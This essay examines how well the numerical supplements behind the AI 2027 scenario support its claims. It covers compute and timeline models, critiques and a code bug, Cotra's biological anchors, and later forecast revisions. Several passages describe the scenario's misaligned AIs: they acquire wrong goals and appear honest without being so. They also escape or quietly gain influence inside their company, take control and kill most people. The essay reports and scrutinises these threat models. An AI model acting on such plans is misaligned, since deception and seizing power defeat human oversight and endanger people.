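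A model can also draw attention away from considerations that are hard to quantify. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AIs can complete, mostly using well-defined software tasks. Another reader of the exchange between titotal and Lifland pointed out that graphic design, writing or forecasting would produce drastically different curves. Someone who predicts the automation of AI research from METR's curve must judge how well software tasks represent the whole job. People arguing about the exact shape of the curve can easily forget that judgment.

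The least bad model may still not be good enough to use. If the best available model is typically wrong by ten years, it can't help someone who needs to know whether superhuman AI will arrive within three. Lifland compared his model with other models, but people deciding what to do need to compare it with whatever they would otherwise rely on.

### Doing nothing also assumes something

A writer on AI governance made that comparison in another reply to titotal. The writer admired the critique and had independently distrusted the model's accelerating growth, and set its probability to about zero when running the code. But they rejected titotal's conclusion that people shouldn't base life decisions on such work. Their reason extends Epstein's argument to decisions, since someone who ignores *AI 2027* and stays in the same job is also acting on a model, roughly that staying put is usually the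 right move.

titotal had recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The writer doubted that such plans exist in AI governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state-level policy at once, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise first, and a compromise could work badly in both cases. As for private life, the writer thought that saving less or delaying children for a few years was a fair hedge.

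A rough forecast can be good enough for some of these decisions if its likely errors are too small to change them. Suppose that preparing for early AGI costs $1,000 and would prevent a $10,000 loss if early AGI came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10%. If a model gives 30% and is twice too high, the true figure is 15% and preparing is still worthwhile. If the model is five times too high, the true figure is 6% and preparing is a mistake.

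The writer's case for preparing, however, mainly required a reasonable chance of AGI within our lifetimes, which the writer thought followed from extreme uncertainty and recent progress. Someone could accept this case and still give no weight to the dates from *AI 2027*'s model. The writer also granted that false alarms might do more damage in governance than missed warnings, because forecasters who are wrong can lose the legitimacy they need to be heard again.

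## Which parts of AI 2027 do its numbers support?

Someone who accepts every date in *AI 2027* could still reject its ending. The "race" ending depends on a chain of steps that starts with the growth of computing power, includes a vote by a committee of officials and executives to continue despite warning signs, and ends with the deaths of almost everyone. The AI Futures Project's five supplements give these steps very different kinds of support, and none covers the last three steps.

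| Link in the story | Supplement | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows | Compute | Industry data, extended by a model of chip supply |
| AI automates coding | Timelines | Data and judgmental inputs, run through a simulation |
| AI rapidly improves itself | Takeoff | Judgmental inputs and small polls, run through a simulation |
| China steals the model | Security | Judgmental estimates, helped by workshop polls |
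| AIs acquire the wrong goals | AI goals | Argument in words, then three authors' guesses |
| Oversight fails | AI goals and security, in part | Argument in words and rough estimates |
| Leaders choose to race | None | Judgment, helped by tabletop exercises |
| AIs take control | None | Argument in words |
| AIs kill almost everyone | None | Judgment, on which the authors differ |

### Chips, coding and self-improvement

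AI 2027's projections of computing power have the firmest support. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) modelled the supply of AI chips by looking for bottlenecks in production. Others can measure computing power too, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of it for AI tripled in 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* drew heavily on Dean's work for its regional projections, which are useful even if no AI takeover happens. Readers can also check the arithmetic. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that OpenBrain's new data centres could train a model with 10²⁸ operations, "a thousand times more than GPT-4", but by their own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, it is 500 times.

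In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) also started from measurements, using METR's data on the length of tasks that AIs can complete. They then had to guess how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to handle. Lifland's central guess was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The simulations also include the political assumption that no government or company deliberately slows AI down.

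The takeoff supplement has much less data. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. For each later milestone, they estimated how long humans would take to reach it without AI help, and how much AI would speed them up. If a step would take humans three years and AI makes research five times faster, it takes three-fifths of a year. The simulation also lets the speedup grow along the way.

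To estimate the speedup from an AI that matches the best human researchers, AI 2027 first multiplied guesses about the AI's separate benefits and got 417 times. This felt too high to the forecasters, who chose 25 after two other methods gave 26 and 24. Those two methods combined more guesses with informal surveys, including a Twitter poll with 185 responses and answers from eight of the forecasters' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. With these inputs, the median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story. The 80% range ran from June 2027 to after 2100, which is compatible with the story and with most rival scenarios.

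### Theft and motives

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) bases its forecast of the theft on judgment and on polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading US model before 2030. That is some support for a theft by 2030, but AI 2027 puts it in early 2027, and people who attend such workshops may be unusually worried about theft.

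Some of the security figures depend on the story. Ten participants in a later poll gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a theft within a month. Dean raised this estimate slightly, partly because the scenario's fast progress made closer government scrutiny likely, and so expected the government to find out within four weeks. This adjustment is reasonable for working out what would follow if the story's pace were right, but the adjusted figure can't also be evidence for the story.

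The supplement on goals, *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), is mostly an essay. It sets out six hypotheses about the goals that an AI called Agent-3 might have. Agent-3 might follow its written rules, do what its developers intended, or seek whatever is rewarded in training. It might also pursue proxies, which are goals that coincided with reward during training. In one experiment, researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner.

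The experiment shows that training can give an AI the wrong goal, but not which goal a far more capable AI would acquire. Kokotajlo called predicting this "more an art than a science (if even that)". He also raised an obvious objection, that an AI might simply learn the intended goals, since they would earn high rewards in training too.

The supplement ends its main text with a table of "rough guesses". Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the pursuit of reward would be prominent among Agent-3's goals, while his co-author Thomas Larsen gave 5%. The guesses for different goals add up to more than 100% because an AI could have several at once. No calculation produced these percentages, though they look much like those in the other supplements.

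By the end of the story, a later model, Agent-4, values things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge, power and resources, for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, published in August 2026, Lifland said the team had to force itself to pick a specific goal, and he recalled giving this one "maybe 10% or 20% or something". That estimate covers only this goal, and the team thought misalignment was the most likely outcome overall. The estimate is also compatible with the goals supplement, where the three authors gave 50%, 80% and 50% to a broader category that includes proxies. Those guesses were about Agent-3 and allowed for it to have other goals as well.

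The numbers only indirectly support AI 2027's account of oversight. Kokotajlo assumed that about 95% of research effort would go into making the AIs more capable, and argued that training might reward an AI for appearing honest rather than being honest. The security supplement includes rough odds of AIs escaping human control of their servers, although the AIs in the story prefer to stay inside the company and gain influence there.

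### After April 2027

The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 tabletop exercises in which players act out the arrival of AGI. The exercises start in April 2027, just after the theft. The project's *About Us* calls this the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, players' choices lead to very different futures. In some games governments leave power to the leading company, in some the AIs do what humans intend, and a few games end in a third world war.

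Such exercises can reveal possibilities that the authors missed, but they can't show how likely a real committee would be to vote for racing, because the results depend on who plays and what the organisers tell them.

A scenario that always chooses the most likely next event can leave out events that will probably happen eventually. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Such a scenario would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The authors therefore had to decide how many surprises to include, and Lifland thought they had probably included too few.

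AI 2027 gives reasons for the takeover but doesn't model it. Lifland argued that an AI that escaped would have few chips and might alert people to the danger, while one that stayed could gradually take charge of the company and then advise the government. This is a serious argument that readers can judge without mathematics. The case for the timing is weaker. The AIs become superintelligent in December 2027 but wait until 2030 to kill people, supposedly to make sure they can survive without human help. When Filan asked why they wait so long, Lifland said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

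He also gave less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thought such an AI would need very few of its resources to keep humans alive. So an author can accept every earlier step in the scenario and still think the last one probably won't happen.

Lifland has tried modeling these links for alignment in a very simple way. In his model, the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. He doubted that a more elaborate model would help until someone could estimate how training shapes an AI's goals. Without such an estimate, a simulation could still produce a percentage and a chart, but readers might mistake the team's guess about goals for a result.

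### The story came before two of the models

Lifland wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo's median forecast was then about 2027. He thought AIs were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. METR published the data behind the timelines supplement about a year later, so the supplement's simulation can't have been the original source of the story's date.

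According to Lifland's account on AXRP, the supplements influenced the story to different degrees. The team did much of the compute forecast early and "basically just ported" it into the scenario. It also wrote out hypotheses about the AIs' goals before putting the one it thought most likely into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but otherwise these two forecasts were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

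A model built to explain an existing belief can still be right, and the forecasts based on these models put superhuman coding later than the story's March 2027. After allowing for factors outside the models, the forecasters' medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for the FutureSearch group. Lifland also said his median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 after he worked on the timelines forecast.

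March 2027 appears in both the story and the takeoff supplement, but the authors took the date from the story and used it as an input to the supplement, so the agreement between the two isn't additional evidence for it. The compute figures are more independent and have the best data behind them, but Lifland said that the team could adjust them a bit without changing the story very much.

The team had also begun to doubt one assumption but kept it because changing it would have affected the whole plot. In the story, OpenBrain is clearly ahead of every other American company, as OpenAI seemed to be in early 2024. By the time of publication, the team suspected that several companies would be close together. Lifland thought a closer race might make companies more reckless but also spread power among them. A closer race could therefore change the takeover substantially, but none of the supplements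 examines that possibility.

### Can figures about chips lend weight to claims about motives?

If readers believe the claims about takeover more because the same document has careful figures on chips and coding, they are extending the authority of the modelled claims to claims that weren't modelled. Some increase in belief is justified, because the takeover can't happen without the earlier steps.

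Suppose a reader gives superhuman coding a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and gives AIs a 30% chance of taking over if it does. The chance of both is 6%. If good evidence about chips and coding raises the first figure to 40%, the chance of both should rise to 12%. But if the reader is so impressed that they also raise the second figure to 50%, the chance of both becomes 20%. The evidence doesn't justify the extra eight points, because counting chips doesn't show what goals an AI will have. Evidence of rapid self-improvement could justify a smaller increase in the second figure, since faster progress would leave less time for safety work.

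This is an inference about readers, and nobody appears to have measured it. No prominent critic seems to have made the argument link by link, either. titotal comes close in complaining about a short story with a toy model attached, but concentrates on the model used to forecast dates. The scenario's presentation does make such a transfer easy. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the whole work as "research-backed", and a panel of numerical forecasts runs beside the story.

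Dieckmann's experiments with intelligence reports, described earlier, provide some indirect evidence too. A numerical probability tended to make the analyst seem more knowledgeable and trustworthy. Readers who trust a forecaster more because of one number may also trust the forecaster's claims that have no number. The experiment proposed earlier, in which people read a scenario with or without its backing, could test this by also asking how likely a takeover would be *if* superhuman coding arrived in 2027. A higher answer from those who saw the backing would suggest that their trust extended to claims without numbers.

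The authors were open about their uncertainty. Kokotajlo posted a version of the goals forecast on the forum LessWrong as *What goals will AIs have?*, subtitled "A list of hypotheses", and the supplement describes the authors as "extremely uncertain". They called the whole task impossible but worth attempting, partly because writing a complete story can reveal connections they had missed. They also wrote two endings, partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident.

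However, the two endings express less uncertainty than they seem to. They share the same story until late 2027, including the theft and the misaligned AIs, and China's AIs remain misaligned even in the hopeful ending. A reader could come away unsure whether humanity survives but quite sure that AIs will turn against their makers. AI 2027 calls its task impossible, but that caveat doesn't correct this impression because it applies to the chip figures as much as to the AIs' motives. The remark that the story stops being anywhere near robust after April 2027 would help more, but it appears in the instructions for a game, on the page about the organisation.

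## Do AI forecasting models tell us more than their authors' guesses?

*AI 2027*'s timelines model came too late to be the source of the story's dates, but its authors could still have learned something from it. People can learn from a model if some of its inputs are measurements, or if the inputs have consequences that nobody had worked out. AI forecasters have now published and revised enough models to show that this happens, and that surprising results are sometimes caused by bugs.

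### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such an AI with how much somebody would be willing to pay for. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. Nobody knew how many a transformative AI would need, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which she called biological anchors. Most were based on the human brain, and one on all the calculations that animals' brains had performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the guesses and calculated when more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the training affordable, which gave a median date of around 2050.

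In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found that the model's strangest inputs hardly affected its forecast. The highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed the date. The serious mistake was in the estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which Cotra said was the part of the model she had "spent the least time thinking" about.

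Cotra's main source covered six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. For transformative AI she assumed about 30%, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimize something that nobody has built yet. Later data from Epoch AI put the figure for leading models at about 200%, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

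Small differences in a growth rate matter a great deal over such a large gap. Cotra's inputs had the effective computation behind the best models growing about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Suppose a transformative AI needs 10¹² times as much as GPT-3 did. The wait is then

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Cotra's own date was later than the first figure implies, partly because this calculation assumes that growth never slows. The forecaster Tom Davidson published a successor to the model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

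Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones first, making the calculation irrelevant. By Alexander's account, no such discovery had happened by early 2026, and progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI sooner.

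Someone who read only Cotra's headline date in 2020 would have done better to listen to Yudkowsky. But her model let other people find the faulty input and replace it, which they couldn't have done with a hunch that AI would arrive around 2050. The repair took years, though, and in the meantime the model gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research had traced this overconfidence partly to Cotra's use of single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. *AI 2027*'s timelines model had the same fault in its most important input.

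### How the timelines model works

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They used a success rate of 80%. The calculation has six steps:

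1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs: ten years for Lifland, a month and a half for Jurkovic.
3. Choose how long the next doubling takes, with a central value of 4.5 months. Later doublings then take the same time, less time (a 45% chance in Lifland's version) or more time (10%).
4. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.
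5. Shorten the total, because AIs will increasingly speed up the research that improves them.
6. Repeat with thousands of random draws from the ranges.

The authors preferred their more complicated method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts with the date when AIs match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower target and adds time for the remaining gaps between doing well-defined tasks and doing the job. Using the central values, titotal counts about 18 months for extending the time horizon and 24.5 months for steps that the forecasters estimated directly.

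| Method, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | not done |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |

The table gives medians, with 80% ranges in brackets. Jurkovic and FutureSearch used the same method, but their medians in the bottom row are five years apart because they put different guesses into it. FutureSearch explained that real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, so its forecasters treated them as a serious bottleneck.

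titotal found that some of the data in the write-up had no direct effect on the result. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which reached the best human's level between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation never uses this curve. It draws the date from a range that each forecaster entered by hand, running from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

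Fitting the curve also required a guess, because the forecasters had to choose the highest score an AI could ever reach. When titotal estimated that limit from the data instead, the curve levelled off almost at once. Lifland replied that the estimated limit was only half of what known solutions already scored, so a guess was better. He was right about that, and the write-up did list the ranges that the simulation used, which titotal had at first overlooked. Still, presenting the fitted curve comes close to what Romer calls mathiness, because a reader who saw it would naturally assume that it produced the forecast.

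### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

titotal's most important objection concerns the accelerating branch of the time-horizon method, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

Lifland's target of ten years is 20,000 hours, counting 2,000 working hours a year. That is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. With T at 4.5 months, the time needed is

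4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months.

Now suppose that today's AIs could manage only 15 nanoseconds, a time horizon 60 billion times shorter. They would need almost 36 more doublings, but the total would rise only to 45 months. As in the earlier example of 20 shrinking doublings, the total has a limit, here 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same change would add more than 13 years.

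| Each doubling is shorter by | Months from 15 minutes to 10 years | Months from 15 nanoseconds to 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 234 |
| 5% | 51 | 84 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

These figures omit the model's research speedups, which would shorten all of them. They also cover only one branch of the model. A Reddit user, whom titotal credited, ran the original simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds with all its branches. The most common date was still 2026, but the median was 2035.

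Raising this input from 0% to 10% halves the wait starting from a 15-minute time horizon, yet the original model gave the input no range. Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed by a factor of 80 about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs, but in this branch the model reaches their two targets less than eight months apart. The result therefore depended far more on a number they had silently agreed on than on their biggest visible disagreement.

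The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, answers the nanosecond example well. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a much less capable AI should have a much slower first doubling, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen T. On the same curve, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and an AI would need about 159 years to reach 15 minutes. The curve is therefore less absurd than it looks, but the date it predicts still depends heavily on T and the 10%. No data fixed the 10%, and METR's data left T uncertain, since time horizons had doubled every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently.

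### Six curves through the same points

In mid-2025, titotal drew six curves that time horizons might follow, each with a plausible rationale, to show how little the data settled. titotal endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. Some fit well only if you ignore the older measurements.

| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
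| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The recent fast pace continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth soon levels off | never | never |

The answers range from less than a year to never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit well on the project's own blog. The forecasters therefore had to choose between curves on other grounds.

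The forecasters' main argument was that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do any task people can do, however long it takes them. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made the same argument. The forecasters added that long projects depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that acquires those skills for a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year project.

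These are reasonable grounds for expecting acceleration eventually, but they don't show that it had begun in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland tested the 10% figure against his own experience of coding, without first checking what his answers would imply. His comparison of hours with weeks implied a figure of about 7%, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%, so no single percentage fits both. For the next model he chose a central value of 8%, because 30% fitted past data badly and seemed too fast compared with other trends. He acknowledged that this was weak evidence.

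### The nine-month bug

In their first reply, in June 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes, including that a graph the team had circulated didn't come from the model, and announced the $500 payment to titotal. But they defended adjusting inputs by judgment where data were missing, and they kept their core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They initially wrote that the criticisms wouldn't significantly move their overall median, then edited the reply to say that the criticisms plausibly would.

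titotal had found the largest error by running the model backwards. AI assistance at the start of the simulation made research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. Going back to 2022, that factor fell to about 0.6, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down. The cause was the way the code filled in values between 1.1 and 8.5, Lifland's estimate for when superhuman coders arrive. Halfway there, it gave

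√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had intended to apply this method only to the speedup above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The code therefore had AIs accelerating their own development far too early. The AI Futures Project says that fixing this alone moved the median date nine months later. A second critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems and also received $500. After the team addressed both critics' points and made a few improvements of its own, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

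Both sides can claim some support from these figures. A 30% chance is still a serious possibility, as the authors had maintained. But that conclusion is modest enough to hold after almost any correction. The original model had also produced a stronger result, that superhuman coders were more likely than not by the end of 2027, and that result failed within months of outsiders reading the code.

### Models that changed their authors' minds

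The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that the timelines model changed its authors' opinions, so it did more than repeat them. When Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to 2028 in February 2025, he gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason. But he added that he probably found the argument convincing because recent events, such as slower gains from the main stage of training, had already shaped his intuitions. So the model may have helped him put a number on a change of mind that had already begun.

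Lifland's case is clearer. Early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected, and his median fell from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2031 by April 2025. He went back to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections. In November, after about 18 months of modelling, he returned to 2035 when he saw preliminary results from a new model. The models had produced results he hadn't guessed, but at least one of those results was false.

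The AI Futures Project released its new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), in December. It forecasts when AIs will automate coding, then when they will match the best humans at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how quickly they will improve themselves after that. Its forecast for the automation of coding was three to five years later than the old time-horizon method's. With Lifland's central inputs, the old method's accelerating branch gave January 2027 for superhuman coders, and the new model gave December 2031. The team broke down this five-year difference roughly as follows.

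| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AIs speed up research less before they automate coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as staff | 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

New measurements of time horizon account for only 0.6 years of this, or about an eighth. Most of the rest came from changing the model. For instance, the old version implied that if AIs permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The team had written this assumption into its own code without realizing it, which weakens Epstein's case for writing models down.

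The five-year revision improved the model, since each of the four largest changes corrected an omission that most modelers would recognize. But all four moved the date later. Unrelated errors would probably have partly cancelled out, so this suggests that the first model leaned towards early dates. And a forecast that moves five years when its authors add some missing factors could easily move again when they add more. Lifland allowed for this by moving his own forecast from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible unknown mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo felt that automated coding was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

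### Eight parameters instead of 33

A more useful test is whether a different model gives a similar answer. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa built a model with eight parameters in place of the new model's 33. He found the larger model far too sensitive to one of its parameters, the rate at which doublings get easier or harder. Changing that rate could move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

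Kwa's model tracks f, the fraction of AI research that AIs can do, instead of time horizons. If AIs do their share almost instantly and people concentrate on the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). Automating half the work doubles the pace, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast, before allowing for limits on computing power and the growing difficulty of discoveries. The model's median date for 99% automation was 2032. Only two inputs affected that date much: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much better AIs must become to automate a larger share of the work.

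That result shows that a model can forecast a date in the early 2030s without assuming that time horizons accelerate, the assumption titotal had attacked most. Kwa concluded that the larger model's findings were fairly robust. But he took his inputs from "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", so the two forecasts could share the same errors, as the thousands of solar projections did. He also doubted that anyone could test the model against past data, because AIs had automated very little research before 2025.

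### From time horizons to coding speed

The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestone was now an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. Both forecasters had concluded from new measurements that time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that judgment alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

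Time horizons were also becoming harder to measure. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge such a model.

In August the team changed its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder and people strongly disagreed about whether growth would accelerate. A year earlier, titotal had complained about the second problem.

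The method they now preferred starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when automated coders arrived. The quantity must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

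log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

giving May 2028. Changing the inputs shows where the uncertainty lies.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |

The value of 32 comes from the team's full model. The low value for present uplift comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high value comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

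This seems to be an improvement. The answer still varies by more than two and a half years, but most of that variation now comes from a quantity researchers can measure. By contrast, no experiment in 2025 could have shown whether a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of six weeks or ten years.

The team also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company and kept the time-horizon method as a third approach. All three approaches gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo saw as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for each. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

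The three authors' final forecasts also remained far apart. Lifland and colleagues put the median date for automated coding at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of happening by April 2030, while Lifland gave it the same chance by October 2070. They shared a model and had discussed much the same evidence, so most of that 40-year gap must come from judgment.

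The agreement between the three methods did not prevent new evidence from surprising all three forecasters less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

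Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for AIs that can replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. A guess about dates can't be updated in this way, and the team had given such updating as one reason for publishing models. But when an observation falls among the most extreme 4% of a model's runs, the model may well be wrong, and the remaining runs share its faults. The team examined several possible faults without reaching a firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the team members now expect such AIs to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

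## Do readers look past the headline to the appendix?

Outsiders could correct *AI 2027*'s timelines model because the AI Futures Project had published its code. But that helps other readers only if they open the appendix or hear from someone who has. The project doesn't seem to have released figures on how many visitors opened the scenario's supplements. Such figures exist for biomedical articles, which also increasingly put technical detail in separate files. *FAIR-SMART expands access to supplementary materials for research transparency* reports that 40% of 2023 articles in the PubMed Central archive have at least one such file.

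### About one visit in 300

In *Editorial Evaluation, Peer Review, and Publication of Research Papers*, Flanagin, Christiansen and colleagues examined the 374 research articles that *JAMA* and two related medical journals published in 2016. All but two had online supplements. The researchers counted how often people viewed or downloaded the articles and supplements up to March 2017.

| Journal | Median uses of an article | Median uses of a supplement | Supplement uses per 1,000 article uses |
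|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 10,918 | 37 | 3.4 |
| *JAMA Internal Medicine* | 3,573 | 12 | 3.4 |
| *JAMA Pediatrics* | 1,386 | 5 | 3.6 |

Wikipedia's readers also rarely open the sources. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) covers a month of visits to the English edition. People clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page loads, and nobody clicked on 93% of the 24 million web addresses that the articles cited. Hovering over a footnote takes less effort, but people did that in only 1.4% of page loads.

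In surveys, people describe themselves as far more diligent. Price, Schroter and colleagues (2018) surveyed authors, reviewers and readers from 17 journals for *Role of supplementary material in biomedical journal articles*. Of the 911 who answered as readers, 80% said they had read supplementary material with their last article. But at most 27% routinely read all of any one type, and 30% to 40% ignored raw data, perhaps the nearest equivalent to a forecaster's simulation code. In *Insights and opinions of readers*, a survey by a journal for medical librarians, 14% of respondents said they opened appendices or data often, 49% sometimes, and 37% rarely or never.

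These answers are hard to reconcile with the usage counts. Only 14% of the people Price and colleagues invited replied, and the typical respondent in the readers' group had published about 41 papers. They may have been thinking of an article that mattered to their own research, whereas the counts include everyone who glanced at a page and left. The surveys probably describe specialists, while the counts describe ordinary visits, which are most of what a viral scenario gets. At the rate in the table, visitors to *AI 2027* would have opened a supplement about 3,400 times per million visits. Many early readers worked in AI, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher, but that would still be only about one visit in 30.

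### Reviewers and ministers skip things too

An appendix might need only a few readers if they are the right ones. Journals rely on reviewers to read supplements closely, but in the three medical journals, reviewers commented on the supplements of only 34% of the papers that had them. Flanagin and colleagues classed 155 of those comments as substantive, so at most 11% of the 1,421 papers received a substantive comment on the supplement. Pop and Salzberg (2015), in *Use and mis-use of supplementary material in science publications*, describe a six-page article in *Science* with 165 pages of supplement, whose main text mentioned only 9 of the 25 supplementary figures. They took this as a sign that neither reviewers nor editors had looked closely. Conferences often tell reviewers that reading the supplement is optional, according to *Ten simple rules for writing a peer review*.

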